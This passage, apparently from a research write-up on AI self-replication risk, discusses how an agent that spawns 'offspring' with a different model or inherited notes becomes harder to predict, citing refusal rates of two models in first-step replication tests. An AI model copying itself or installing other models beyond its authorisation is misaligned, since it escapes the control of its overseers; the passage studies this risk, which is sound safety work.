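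Even if only risk matters, what the offspring inherits affects how well we can predict its behaviour. We can learn a good deal about a copy with the same weights and instructions from tests of the parent, but much less if the agent has installed a different model. In Air and colleagues' first-step tests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to take part in 10 percent of runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 62 percent, though the prompts weren't all the same. If Claude installs Qwen, the lineage might therefore end because Qwen refuses to continue it. Inherited notes could also change how later generations behave, even if the weights stay the same.
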